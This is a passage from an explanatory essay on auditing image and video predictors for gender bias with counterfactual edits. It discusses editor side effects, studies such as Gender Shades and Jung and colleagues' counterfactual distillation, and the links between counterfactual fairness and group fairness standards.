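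Side changes that cancel out in the mean can still raise the counterfactual disparity, the share of pairs on which the answer changes. For example, if an editor adds a smile to half of the men and removes one from the other half, the mean difference in score is zero for a system that ignores gender. But if the system invites everyone who scores at least 0.50, the smile changes alone can reverse its decisions, by lifting one applicant from 0.46 to 0.52 and dropping another from 0.54 to 0.48.

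Newer generators still have these problems. Chen and colleagues, who edited their portraits with Nano Banana Pro, warn that even edits restricted to the face can alter apparent age or expression, and sometimes the hair, the neckline or small parts of the background. They therefore present their results as disparities under one standardized editing procedure.

### Why more pairs do not help

A larger sample reduces random error but not the bias from side changes. In the false alarm above, suppose the score differences vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 16 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.01, so a careful auditor would report no clear effect. With 1,600 pairs, the interval runs from −0.045 to −0.035, and the auditor would be confident of a penalty that doesn't exist.

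Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this kind of error with text, where they could add the side change themselves. They tested reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. They asked whether starting with a vowel changes the score a reward model gives a film review. It should make almost no difference. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, rewrite every review so that those starting with a vowel started with a consonant, and vice versa.

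GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked. In one case, the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when the rewrite removed both the review's opening vowel and its spelling mistakes. Comparing originals with rewrites therefore made the vowel appear to lower the score, and this false effect grew as the researchers misspelled more words.

To fix this, they rewrote each review twice. The second rewrite restored the opening vowel but not the typos, and it also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, gave an effect near zero no matter how many typos the originals contained.

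An auditor could do the same with portraits by editing a man to look like a woman, editing the result to look like a man again, and comparing the two edited pictures. If both have the same artefacts, $A$ cancels, and so does any side change the editor makes in both directions, such as smoothing the skin. But an editor that adds a smile to "women" may remove it from "men", and the 0.06 then stays in the comparison. Reber and colleagues assume that side changes do not depend on the direction of the edit, but many side changes in a gender edit do, because they come from correlations with gender.

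### When the effects do not add up

The sum also assumes that a smile is worth the same on every face. Reber and colleagues need a similar assumption for their correction. Here is a hiring system that violates it:

| Apparent gender | Score without a smile | Score with a smile |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Woman | 0.55 | 0.64 |

An editor that turns an unsmiling man into a smiling woman raises the score by 0.04, even though an unsmiling woman scores 0.05 less than an unsmiling man. If the auditor knows from other tests that a smile adds 0.06 to a man's score and subtracts that amount, the estimated gender effect is −0.02 rather than −0.05. The subtraction fails because a smile adds 0.09 to a woman's score.

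With $t$ for gender and $u$ for the other features, as before, one can always split the difference exactly:

$$f(t',u')-f(t,u)=\big[f(t',u)-f(t,u)\big]+\big[f(t',u')-f(t',u)\big].$$

The first bracket is the gender effect at the original expression, and the second is the effect of the side changes on a face that already looks like a woman's. To compute either one, the auditor needs the score for a picture of an unsmiling woman, and the editor failed to produce that picture. Even with it, "the gender effect" has two correct values here, −0.05 for people who don't smile and −0.02 for people who do.

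### The benchmark built from photographs

The effect of side changes on a real audit is easiest to see in research on gender classifiers, which label a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial classifiers on the 1,270 parliamentary portraits of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. They found these error rates:

| Classifier | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
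|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Poor photographs from some parliaments might have caused the gap, so the researchers also looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were more uniform and included many people of both skin types. Microsoft's classifier made mistakes there only on darker-skinned women. Even so, *Gender Shades* cautions that darker skin alone may not be responsible, because it may go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the classifiers' training photographs.

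### The experiment with synthetic faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to separate skin tone from the features that go with it. They used StyleGAN2, a successor to StyleGAN trained on portraits from Flickr. People rated 5,000 faces it generated at random, and the researchers fitted attribute directions to these ratings, then adjusted them to reduce side changes. For each of 1,000 starting points, they generated eight faces, one for every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and masculine or feminine appearance.

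The researchers expected side changes despite the adjustment, so they had people rate all 8,000 pictures too. Five people judged each picture on each of eight scales: gender, skin colour, hair length, age, facial hair, makeup, smiling and how fake it looked. The two rounds produced about 520,000 ratings and took about ten hours. At 1.2 cents per rating, they would have cost about $6,200.

The researchers used the raters' judgments as the ground truth, instead of the attributes they had tried to generate. If they tried to generate a woman but the raters saw a man, the picture counted as a man, and a classifier's answer of "female" counted as an error. The raters also recorded beards, smiles and other features that had changed along with the intended attribute.

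Next, the researchers removed faces that looked fake and faces whose gender, skin tone or hair length was ambiguous, which left 5,713 pictures. Removing children and teenagers, to match the parliamentarians, left 5,335. They tested two classifiers they had trained themselves, one on CelebA and one on FairFace, so that others could repeat the work. On photographs of parliamentarians, both classifiers showed the known pattern of doing worst on dark-skinned women.

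The synthetic faces gave different results. Both classifiers made more errors on women than on men, and more on women with short hair than on women with longer hair. But when gender and hair length stayed the same, changing skin tone had no consistent effect.

To separate the attributes further, Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts a classifier's errors from the ratings:

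$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_j x_{ij}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of an error on picture $i$, and each $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the picture has attribute $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The 17 attributes included "beard", "short hair" and "senior". A coefficient $\beta_j$ of 1 multiplies the odds of an error by about 2.7, which would raise a 5% error rate to 12.5%. Facial hair had the largest coefficients, followed by gender, hair length and makeup. Age mattered too, but the coefficients for skin tone were close to zero.

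### Skin tone, hair and the shape of the face

A separate experiment supports the result for skin tone. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) changed the brightness of the skin in real photographs of parliamentarians, without a generative model, and ran the pictures through IBM's classifier. Lightening the skin of 212 dark-skinned women corrected the gender label for only five of them with a simple shift in brightness, and for nine with a more realistic method. The realistic method changed the score by a small but statistically significant amount on average.

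The case for hair length is weaker. Muthukumar and colleagues labelled the women's hair by hand and found short hair on 72% of the dark-skinned women and 46% of the light-skinned women. They report the following accuracy for IBM's classifier:

| Hair | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 75% | 90% |
| Long | 92% | 99.5% |

Weighting by these shares gives an accuracy of about 80% for dark-skinned women and 95% for light-skinned women. If the dark-skinned women had the same mix of hair lengths as the light-skinned women, their accuracy would rise only to about 84%. On these figures, hair length explains roughly 4 of the 15 percentage points between the two groups.

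The correlation in the benchmark may also be weaker than the synthetic experiment's account suggests. According to that account, almost none of the light-skinned women have short hair, but the two teams probably used different cutoffs between short and long hair.

Muthukumar and colleagues also cropped the hair out of the photographs, and the gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women persisted. However, they had to use different classifiers for this test, trained on cropped faces. A classifier trained without hair has to rely on other features, so its errors cannot show how much IBM's classifier relied on hair.

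They suspected that differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks, along with makeup, caused the gap. The synthetic experiment could have missed these differences because StyleGAN2 tended to produce white-looking faces, and moving one along a skin-tone direction may darken the skin without changing the face's shape much. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that skin tone by itself had little effect on these classifiers. They don't show that the classifiers worked equally well on dark-skinned women's faces, and the benchmark's error rates show that the commercial ones did not.

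### Added beards and unrated earrings

When Balakrishnan and colleagues lengthened men's hair, the generator often added a beard. Men with long hair may be more likely to have beards in the Flickr photographs, or the method may have created the link. Longer hair could make a classifier more likely to mistake a man for a woman, while a beard makes that mistake less likely. The researchers think the added beards are probably why longer hair didn't raise the error rate for men. If so, this is a real case of masking, like the smile in the hiring example, but the raters had recorded the beards, so the regression could account for them.

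Earrings were a worse problem. The generator tended to add them when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, and the researchers noticed this only after collecting the ratings. Their data had no column for earrings, so the regression could not adjust for them.

If a classifier associates earrings with women, the earrings on the dark-skinned women in the grids would help it classify them correctly. This could hide a disadvantage linked to dark skin, so the main finding may understate the effect of skin tone. The recoloured photographs are some evidence against this, because changing the brightness of skin adds no earrings, and skin tone had little effect there either. However, that experiment used a different classifier.

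Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that an auditor who discovers such a feature can have people rate it, include the ratings in the regression, and correct the generator. These fixes only work for features that someone has noticed. They also note that whether earrings count as part of gender depends on the culture.

### Three conditions for adjustment

The regression is a form of covariate adjustment, which compares cases as if their other recorded features were equal. According to Balakrishnan and colleagues, a coefficient gives the causal effect of its attribute if the equation fits the way the attributes affect errors, includes every relevant attribute, and leaves out any attribute that the attribute of interest influences, because such an attribute can "explain away" part of the effect.

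Their data did not fully meet the condition about fit. The equation gives each attribute one fixed effect on the log odds, regardless of the others, but the effects of skin tone and hair length were not simply additive. The gap in error rates between the sexes was fairly steady among adults but changed for children and older people. The coefficient for gender is therefore an average over gaps of different sizes.

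The earrings violate the completeness condition, and coarse ratings add to the problem. The regression had only two levels for makeup and three for expression, so a smile that grew broader within the category "smile" would not register. In the masking example, if the ratings capture only half of the added smile, adjustment removes 0.03 of the 0.06, and the estimated gender effect is −0.02 when the true effect is −0.05. People also can't rate changes they can't see. Balakrishnan and colleagues discarded faces with obvious artefacts, but acknowledge that subtle artefacts can affect a classifier. An auditor can at best bound the effect of such changes.

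The ban on adjusting for attributes that the treatment influences conflicts with the purpose of the adjustment. The auditor wants to adjust for side changes, which the edit causes by definition. If the treatment is the edit, the auditor can't include any side change in the regression.

One solution is to define the treatment as apparent gender instead. The editor produced both the feminine jaw and the smile in the picture, so the smile is a by-product of the edit rather than an effect of gender, and adjusting for it makes sense. The same reasoning applies to glasses. But if the auditor counts makeup or hair length as part of gender, adjusting for them removes some of the effect the auditor set out to measure.

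### How adjustment can create an effect

Even for a plain side change such as a smile, adjustment can introduce a new error. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, illustrate this with an imaginary civics class that encourages students to vote. A researcher compares only the students who afterwards say they have little interest in politics. Among those who took the class, these are the students whom even a good class could not interest, and they tend to come from poorer families. Among those who didn't take it, they also include students whom the class would have interested. In this comparison, the students who took the class may vote less than those who didn't, even if the class raised turnout.

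The same thing can happen with portraits. In a set of photos of 100 men, half are studio portraits and half are snapshots. All the men in the studio portraits smile, and none of the men in the snapshots do. The hiring system ignores both gender and smiling, but it scores studio portraits 0.60 and snapshots 0.50, perhaps because of the lighting. The editor makes every man look like a smiling woman but doesn't change the lighting.

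The scores don't change within pairs, so the ordinary within-pair comparison correctly gives zero. An auditor who adjusts for smiling instead compares smiling women with smiling men. The women come from both kinds of photograph and average 0.55, while the smiling men all come from the studio and average 0.60. A regression of the score on gender and smiling gives a gender effect of −0.05 and a smiling effect of +0.10. Both effects are false, and adding more portraits of the same kind would not correct them.

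Montgomery and colleagues show that this bias can be of any size and in either direction. It is also common. In 46.7% of 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, researchers adjusted for a variable that the treatment could have affected, or selected cases based on one.

Balakrishnan and colleagues discarded a third of their synthetic pictures, mostly based on ratings made after the faces were generated. This can unbalance a complete grid, in which every starting face appears once in each of the eight versions. If short-haired women looked ambiguous and were discarded more often than long-haired women, the two remaining groups came from different mixes of starting faces.

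Working with differences inside each pair avoids the error in the studio example. The auditor regresses each pair's change in score on its side changes:

$$f(x_i')-f(x_i)=\tau+\sum_j s_j\,\delta_{ij}+r_i,$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is the change in feature $j$ in pair $i$ and $r_i$ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The lighting is the same in both pictures of a pair, so it drops out. In the false alarm with the glasses, this regression also finds the right answer. The score falls by 0.10 in the pairs that lost their glasses and stays the same in the others, so $\tau$ is zero.

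In the masking example, the editor adds the same smile to every face. No pair changes gender without also changing expression, so the regression can't divide the +0.01 between them. The regression can also be wrong when side changes happen mainly to certain people. If glasses wearers are older and the system penalizes only older women, the regression will attribute part of a real gender penalty to the missing glasses.

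### What the adjusted coefficient estimates

An adjusted coefficient for gender estimates the effect of the edit with the recorded features held fixed. It includes the effects of the target attribute and any unrecorded side changes and artefacts, but excludes any part of gender that the auditor adjusted for. If removing the makeup from the portraits narrows the hiring gap from 0.13 to 0.08, a regression that adjusts for makeup will tend to report 0.08. The auditor is still choosing between the two figures, but does so by selecting which variables to adjust for, and a reader can easily miss that choice.

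In the synthetic experiment, the gender coefficient compares women with men who have the same facial hair, makeup, hair length, age, expression and skin tone. It therefore mostly reflects face shape and unrated features such as earrings, rather than the full difference in a classifier's results between people who look like women and people who look like men. Because hardly any women have beards, the coefficient also depends heavily on beardless faces.

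This makes it risky to rank the coefficients. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, warn against reading every coefficient in a regression as the same kind of effect. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* gives an example with education, occupation and income as influences on health. Education affects health partly by leading to better jobs and higher pay. In a regression with all three, the coefficient for education excludes those paths, while the coefficient for income excludes none, because income comes last in the chain. Education can then look less important than income even if its total effect is larger.

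If beards are one of the ways a face looks male, a larger coefficient for facial hair than for gender doesn't mean that beards affect a classifier's output more than gender does. An auditor who wants the effect of gender together with its usual styling should fit a separate regression that controls for smiles, glasses and earrings but not for beards, makeup or hair length.

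## Can a predictor pass the test and still treat groups unequally?

A perfect edit would avoid the distortions that side changes cause. But it would also hold correlated features such as hair length fixed, so it cannot reveal unequal treatment of groups that results from the predictor's use of those features.

Suppose a hiring system adds 0.2 to the score of anyone with long hair and otherwise ignores gender. Among the applicants, 70% of the women and 10% of the men have long hair. An auditor edits everyone's apparent gender, leaves their hair alone, and finds the same score for both pictures in every pair, so the mean score difference and the counterfactual disparity are both zero. But hair adds 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 to the women's average score and only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the men's, so the men score 0.12 lower on average.

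The auditor has applied the definition correctly. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only features that the protected attribute does not cause. If the causal graph has no arrow from gender to hair length, this system meets the definition, no matter how many men it rejects because of their hair length. If the graph treats hair length as a social effect of gender, a correct edit from male to female must raise the share of men with long hair from 10% to 70%, and the mean score difference is then 0.12.

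Comparing the average scores of real men and women would reveal the same gap but not its cause, which can matter in law. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) cites *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which the US Supreme Court held that a racial disparity in outcomes was not enough to prove discrimination without evidence that race had played a part in the decision.

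### Equalized odds

The simplest group standard is demographic parity, which requires a predictor to give each answer equally often in every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a company could meet this standard by inviting qualified women and unqualified men at the same rate. Demographic parity also rules out a perfectly accurate predictor whenever the groups differ in the outcome.

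Their alternative, equalized odds, compares only people who have the same true label. Let $A$ be the protected attribute, coded 0 or 1, $Y$ the true label and $\hat{Y}$ the predictor's answer. Equalized odds requires

$$P(\hat{Y}=y'\mid A=0,Y=y)=P(\hat{Y}=y'\mid A=1,Y=y)$$

for every true label $y$ and every answer $y'$. The equalized-odds disparity is the largest violation:

$$\max_{y,\,y'}\left|P(\hat{Y}=y'\mid A=0,Y=y)-P(\hat{Y}=y'\mid A=1,Y=y)\right|.$$

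For a yes-or-no predictor, this is the larger of two gaps between the groups, one in the rate of correct "yes" answers and the other in the rate of false "yes" answers.

Suppose the hiring system's score is the chance of an invitation, and hair length has nothing to do with qualifications. Qualified applicants have a 66% chance with short hair and an 86% chance with long hair. The system then invites 80% of the qualified women and 68% of the qualified men. If the chances for unqualified applicants are 16% and 36%, it invites 30% of the unqualified women and 18% of the unqualified men. Both gaps are 12 percentage points, so the disparity is 12 points.

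Equalized odds depends on the accuracy of the labels used as ground truth. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Neighbourhoods with more police have more recorded arrests, so a predictor with equal error rates across groups, measured against those records, can still reproduce the pattern of policing.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

In their 2024 study, presented at the NeurIPS conference, Jung and colleagues asked whether classifiers that pass the counterfactual test also satisfy equalized odds. They trained small image networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA and smiles in LFW. One training method, counterfactual pairing, penalizes the classifier for responding differently to an original picture $x_i$ and its edited version $x_i'$:

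$$L_{\text{pair}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\right\|^2.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of numbers the classifier uses to produce its answer, and $N$ is the number of training pairs. A simpler method adds the edited pictures to the training set. Both methods trained on unfiltered edits. The researchers measured counterfactual disparity on the filtered CelebA-CF and LFW-CF pairs, and equalized odds on the original test photographs. The figures below are percentages or percentage points, averaged over four training runs.

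| Training | CelebA, counterfactual disparity | CelebA, equalized-odds disparity | LFW, counterfactual disparity | LFW, equalized-odds disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.26 | 47.10 | 18.06 | 7.66 |
| Edited pictures added | 4.65 | 44.71 | 12.15 | 7.86 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 2.53 | 51.01 | 9.20 | 8.74 |

Counterfactual pairing cut the counterfactual disparity by three quarters on CelebA and by half on LFW, but the gap between the sexes did not shrink on either dataset. The gap rose by 3.91 points on CelebA, but the ordinary classifier's gap had a standard deviation of 5.57 points across the four runs, so the rise could be chance. The rise of 1.08 points on LFW is also within the variation between runs. These results are too weak to support Jung and colleagues' claim that the gap worsened.

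The CelebA gap is probably so large because most of the blond people in the dataset are women. A classifier can learn to use a feminine appearance as a clue to blond hair, and will then label many blond men as not blond. Because blond men are rare, these mistakes barely affect its overall accuracy, which was 95.5%.

### How a correlated feature limits the gap

To explain the result, Jung and colleagues draw a causal graph with three attributes: the label $Y$ (such as blond hair), the protected attribute $A$ (sex) and a third attribute $G$ (such as hair length). Each attribute has an arrow to the part of the picture that shows it ($X_Y$, $X_A$ or $X_G$), and these parts make up the picture. Sex does not cause $G$ but is correlated with it, perhaps through a common cause.

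Their Theorem 4.1 concerns a counterfactually fair classifier. It states that, for any true label $y$ and answer $y'$,

$$\left|P(\hat{Y}=y'\mid A=0,Y=y)-P(\hat{Y}=y'\mid A=1,Y=y)\right|\leq\sum_{X_Y}P(X_Y\mid Y=y)\max_{X_G,\,X_G'}d(X_G,X_G'),$$

where

$$d(X_G,X_G')=\left|P(\hat{Y}=y'\mid X_Y,X_G)-P(\hat{Y}=y'\mid X_Y,X_G')\right|.$$

The left side is the gap between the sexes among people with the same true label, and $d$ is how much the chance of an answer changes when only $G$ changes. The gap between the sexes can be no larger than the biggest effect that changing $G$ can have on the answer, averaged over the ways the label can appear in a picture.

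The proof starts with each group's rate of "yes" answers, written as an average over what the pictures show. A counterfactually fair classifier does not respond to $X_A$, so $X_A$ cannot cause a gap between the groups. The graph implies that, once the true label is fixed, $X_Y$ has the same distribution among men and women, so it cannot cause a gap either. Any remaining difference must come from $X_G$.

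In the hiring example, we can pair 100 qualified women with 100 qualified men, matching hair length wherever possible. Both people have long hair in 10 pairs and short hair in 30, and these 40 pairs contribute nothing to the gap. Each of the other 60 pairs has a long-haired woman and a short-haired man, whose chances of an invitation differ by 0.2. The gap is therefore 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The theorem's limit is 0.2 because it allows for the worst case, in which every woman has long hair and no man does.

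The theorem gives only an upper bound on the gap, so a classifier that relies heavily on hair length may have no gap. If 40% of both women and men had long hair, the system would invite them at equal rates. But if a counterfactually fair classifier ignores $G$ completely, the bound is zero and equalized odds must hold. In a real portrait, $G$ would have to include every correlated feature that the edit holds fixed, such as hair, earrings, clothing and background.

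### Do the classifiers rely on hair length?

Jung and colleagues tested this by changing the hair in 160 CelebA photographs. They painted rough strokes where hair should appear or disappear, and a diffusion model turned the strokes into a realistic picture. The ordinary classifier's prediction of hair colour changed in 15.3% of cases, compared with 20.4% for the classifier trained with counterfactual pairing. Their explanation is that sex and hair length are both easy shortcuts to the label, so a classifier that can no longer use one relies more on the other.

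This evidence is modest because the difference amounts to about eight photographs, and the hair edits may have changed other cues too, since hair length affects how feminine a face looks. Hair length is also an awkward attribute for testing a hair-colour classifier. Short hair shows less colour, which weakens the theorem's assumption that visible colour does not depend on hair length once the true label is fixed.

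The edited portraits can also be used to test this explanation. Changing a person's apparent sex usually leaves the haircut unchanged, so the two cues conflict. A classifier that uses both should show a smaller gap between the sexes on these pictures, while one that relies mainly on hair should still show a large gap. On the edited CelebA pictures, the equalized-odds disparity was 15.92 points for the ordinary classifier and 62.82 for the one trained with pairing. This fits the explanation well, though the figures come from only 230 filtered pictures.

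In a test on artificial data, the researchers could set how strongly $A$ and $G$ were correlated. They divided CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, into two classes and used two kinds of image distortion as $A$ and $G$. As the correlation grew, pairing kept the counterfactual disparity low but left a larger gap between the groups. At one fairly strong correlation, changing $G$ flipped 41% of the answers from the classifier trained with pairing, compared with 21% for the ordinary one.

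Jung and colleagues looked for candidates for $G$ in real photographs by checking which attributes a simple classifier could read from the internal features of the network trained with pairing. A fringe, a hat and hair length were readable to some extent and strongly correlated with sex. Pale skin was also strongly correlated with sex, but the classifier detected it only about as well as chance, so the network probably did not rely on it.

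### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Their remedy trains a new classifier, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. For each counterfactual pair, the student's target is the average of the teacher's outputs for the two pictures:

$$f_i^{T}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[f_T(x_i)+f_T(x_i')\right].$$

The student has to match this target on both pictures, which makes it less likely to respond to the edit. The target also comes from a teacher that relies less on hair length than a classifier trained with pairing does, so the student tends to rely less on it too. Jung and colleagues call this method counterfactual knowledge distillation. They use an ordinary classifier as the teacher and add the pairing penalty to the student's training.

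On CelebA, it reduced the equalized-odds disparity from 47.10 to 13.23 points and the counterfactual disparity from 10.26% to 4.44%. On LFW, the figures fell from 7.66 to 1.88 points and from 18.06% to 7.94%. These improvements are far larger than the variation between runs. Accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points on CelebA and 1.6 on LFW. Changing hair length now flipped 10.9% of answers.

The choice of teacher matters, as the theory predicts. When the teacher was a classifier trained with pairing, the student's equalized-odds disparity was 34.49 points on CelebA and 9.26 on LFW.

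The method reduces the inequality on CelebA, but the remaining gap of 13 points is still large. MFD, a 2021 method that trains a network to represent the two groups alike, came close to this result when the researchers added edited pictures to its training set, with a gap of 14.36 points and a counterfactual disparity of 3.87%. On LFW, the same combination kept the gap between the sexes to 2.47 points but had a counterfactual disparity of 19.36%, so distillation was clearly better at keeping both measures low.

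### When counterfactual fairness does imply group fairness

These results seem to contradict earlier proofs. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. The core of the argument fits in one line:

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a}=y\mid a)=P(\hat{Y}_{a'}=y\mid a)=P(\hat{Y}_{a'}=y\mid a').$$

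Let $a$ stand for men and $a'$ for women. The first equality is counterfactual fairness averaged over all the men, which means they would get the same distribution of answers if they were women. The second equality means that this counterfactual distribution matches the one for actual women. Together, they imply that men and women get the same distribution of answers.

The second equality requires ignorability, the assumption that the protected attribute is unrelated to everything about people that it does not cause. Rosenblatt and Witter assume this when they require a person's unobserved background factors to be independent of the protected attribute. The hiring example violates this assumption. If an edit makes the men look like women without changing their hair, 10% of them have long hair, compared with 70% of the actual women.

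Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that researchers normally expect ignorability only in a randomized trial. Sex at birth is close to random in a whole population, but most datasets contain only a selected part of it. In their example of law school applicants, some of the men might never have applied if they had been born female, so the actual female applicants do not show what those men would have been like. They also prove that truly counterfactually fair predictors are guaranteed to satisfy demographic parity only if ignorability holds within the selected group. Ignorability is similarly doubtful in CelebA if looks affect the chances of becoming famous differently for men and women.

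Newer work still makes such assumptions. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) shows that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in a model of the admissions data that rules out confounding. *CAFP* (2026) averages a predictor's outputs over both values of the protected attribute. It guarantees demographic parity only if that attribute is independent of all the other features, so a correlation with hair length alone would void the guarantee.

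*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that counterfactual fairness can imply either demographic parity or equalized odds, depending on whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. Equalized odds is the natural standard for a smile classifier because the smile, which is the label, causes what the camera records.

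Anthis and Veitch extend this to a third standard, calibration, which requires a "yes" to be right equally often in each group. They describe three situations:

| How the data became biased | Example | Group standard equivalent to counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded label is wrong more often for one group | Police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution | Demographic parity |
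| The label and the protected attribute affect who is in the data | Sick people and wealthier people have more lab tests | Equalized odds |
| The other features and the protected attribute affect who is in the data | A bank has records only for its own customers | Calibration |

An experiment tested this on census records with a simulated protected attribute and each of the three biases added. For each bias, the matching standard held almost exactly, with a gap of 0.004 or less, while the other two standards showed gaps of 0.08 to 0.82. But the experiment was designed to satisfy the assumptions, so it cannot show how often they hold in real data.

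Anthis and Veitch's theorem excludes the hair example. For counterfactual fairness to be equivalent to equalized odds, the true label must account for any correlation between sex and the features that sex does not cause. But hair length is correlated with sex even among people with the same label, such as those who are all smiling or all blond. Anthis and Veitch also assume that nothing in the model causes the protected attribute or shares a cause with it. Jung and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable for sex as a recorded fact about a person, but not for sex as a set of visible characteristics in a picture. Portraits therefore fall outside the conditions under which the earlier theorems hold, so the results from Jung and colleagues don't refute those theorems.

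### Does equal treatment of groups imply counterfactual fairness?

Rosenblatt and Witter also argue for the reverse, that a trivial modification can make any predictor that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. Their proof treats the predictor's output as the unobserved background factor, which is independent of the protected attribute by demographic parity. They acknowledge that this lets them build a causal model of their choice.

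Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that this confuses a mathematical construction with a real cause. Silva, one of the researchers who introduced counterfactual fairness, holds that neither standard implies the other in general, and gives a counterexample that works even under ignorability. Suppose a predictor ranks each person within their own group:

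$$\hat{Y}=\frac{X-\mu_A}{\sigma_A},$$

where $X$ is a test score, and $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the mean and standard deviation in the person's group. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. But a man who ranks near the top among men might have ranked in the middle among women if he had been a woman. The prediction is the same in both cases only if everyone would keep their relative position. Nobody can check this, because no one has a test score as both a man and a woman.

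Anthis and Veitch avoid such cases by assuming faithfulness, which means that causal effects never cancel exactly. Silva's predictor breaks this assumption because it subtracts the group's mean to cancel the protected attribute's effect on the score. Faithfulness is least plausible for predictors trained to equalize groups, since the training rewards this kind of cancellation.

On LFW, MFD without edited pictures reduced the equalized-odds disparity from 7.66 to 2.15 points, but the classifier still changed its answer on 16.07% of the counterfactual pairs, compared with 18.06% after ordinary training. Jung and colleagues conclude that methods for group fairness do little for counterfactual fairness and that faithfulness probably fails in both datasets. Their CelebA figures support this less clearly, because MFD also cut the counterfactual disparity there, from 10.26% to 4.61%. An auditor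 who finds equal error rates for men and women therefore still has to test how the predictor responds when one person's apparent gender changes.

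## What further problems arise when the edit is made to a video?

Testing how a predictor responds to a person's apparent gender is harder when the input is a video. Suppose the company in the hiring example replaces portraits with recorded interviews. An editor that makes the applicant look like a woman may change how he smiles or moves his lips, as well as his hair and makeup. His voice, gestures and words stay the same and may still signal that he is a man.

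### What an interview scorer takes from a video

Many employers now have applicants record their answers with no interviewer present. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), who ran a field experiment with more than 3,000 job applicants, write that AI is widely used to assess such answers. Not all of these systems analyse the video. HireVue, the longest-running company in the field, had already dropped video analysis by 2022, when *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* examined its tools.

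Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal (2020), in *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations*, describe a scorer that measures facial movement. Their software samples 15 frames per second and estimates, in each frame, the strength of 17 facial movements, such as raising the eyebrows, and six measures of the head's position and rotation. They summarize each movement's curve over time with 11 figures, because an average alone would not distinguish a few broad smiles from a faint smile held throughout. The scorer combines these figures with measurements of speech rhythm, stress and intonation.

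In *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) also included the applicants' wording. They recorded mock interviews with 511 students and trained a model to reproduce human judges' ratings. The model used about 250 measures of the picture (including facial movements and total body motion), 125 of the voice and 7,500 of the words. They withheld each student's gender, but note that vocal features such as pitch and shimmer (tiny variations in loudness) often encode it.

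The judges rated women slightly higher than men on hireability, by 0.11 standard deviations. In the model's scores, the gap was 0.37. For extraversion, the gap grew from 0.09 in the judges' ratings to 0.49 in the model's scores. Part of the increase occurs because the model's scores vary less than the ratings, so the same average gap covers more standard deviations. The model's hireability scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the ratings. A well-calibrated model with that correlation produces scores that vary about 0.43 times as much as the ratings, which would turn a gap of 0.11 into 0.26. The same calculation for extraversion gives 0.19, well below the observed 0.49.

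If a company invited the top 10% of these students by predicted hireability, it would invite 11% of the women and 8% of the men. The ratio of the unrounded rates is 0.70, and US regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as initial evidence of discrimination. However, the sample is small, and the shortfall is about four men. These figures also do not show which cues cause the gap. *To Trust, or Not to Trust?* (2019) found that demographic traits influenced interview-scoring models even though these traits correlated little with the job-relevant features.

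In a newer system, described in *E-AVI* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2026), the video matters less than the audio or the transcript. The scorer is built on a model that takes in all three and extracts timestamped observations from each. On a public set of interview answers, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the reference ratings. The correlation fell to 0.49 without the video, 0.46 without the audio and 0.44 without the transcript. An auditor who edits only the video would therefore leave the two more important inputs unchanged.

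### Edits that change behaviour

If an edit weakens a smile, an interview scorer may lower the score for that reason alone. Suppose an applicant smiles at an intensity of 4, on a scale from 0 to 5, for 12 seconds of a one-minute answer, so his average intensity is 0.8. If the editor turns this into a smile of intensity 2 that lasts 24 seconds, the average is still 0.8, but the peak has halved. The model that Booth and colleagues trained used maximum values as well as medians, so it could respond to this change, which an auditor who compared only the averages would miss.

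*Diffusion Video Autoencoders* (2022) compared older video editors and found visible errors of this kind. One editor opened people's mouths less than in the original video, and another made beards fade as the mouth opened.

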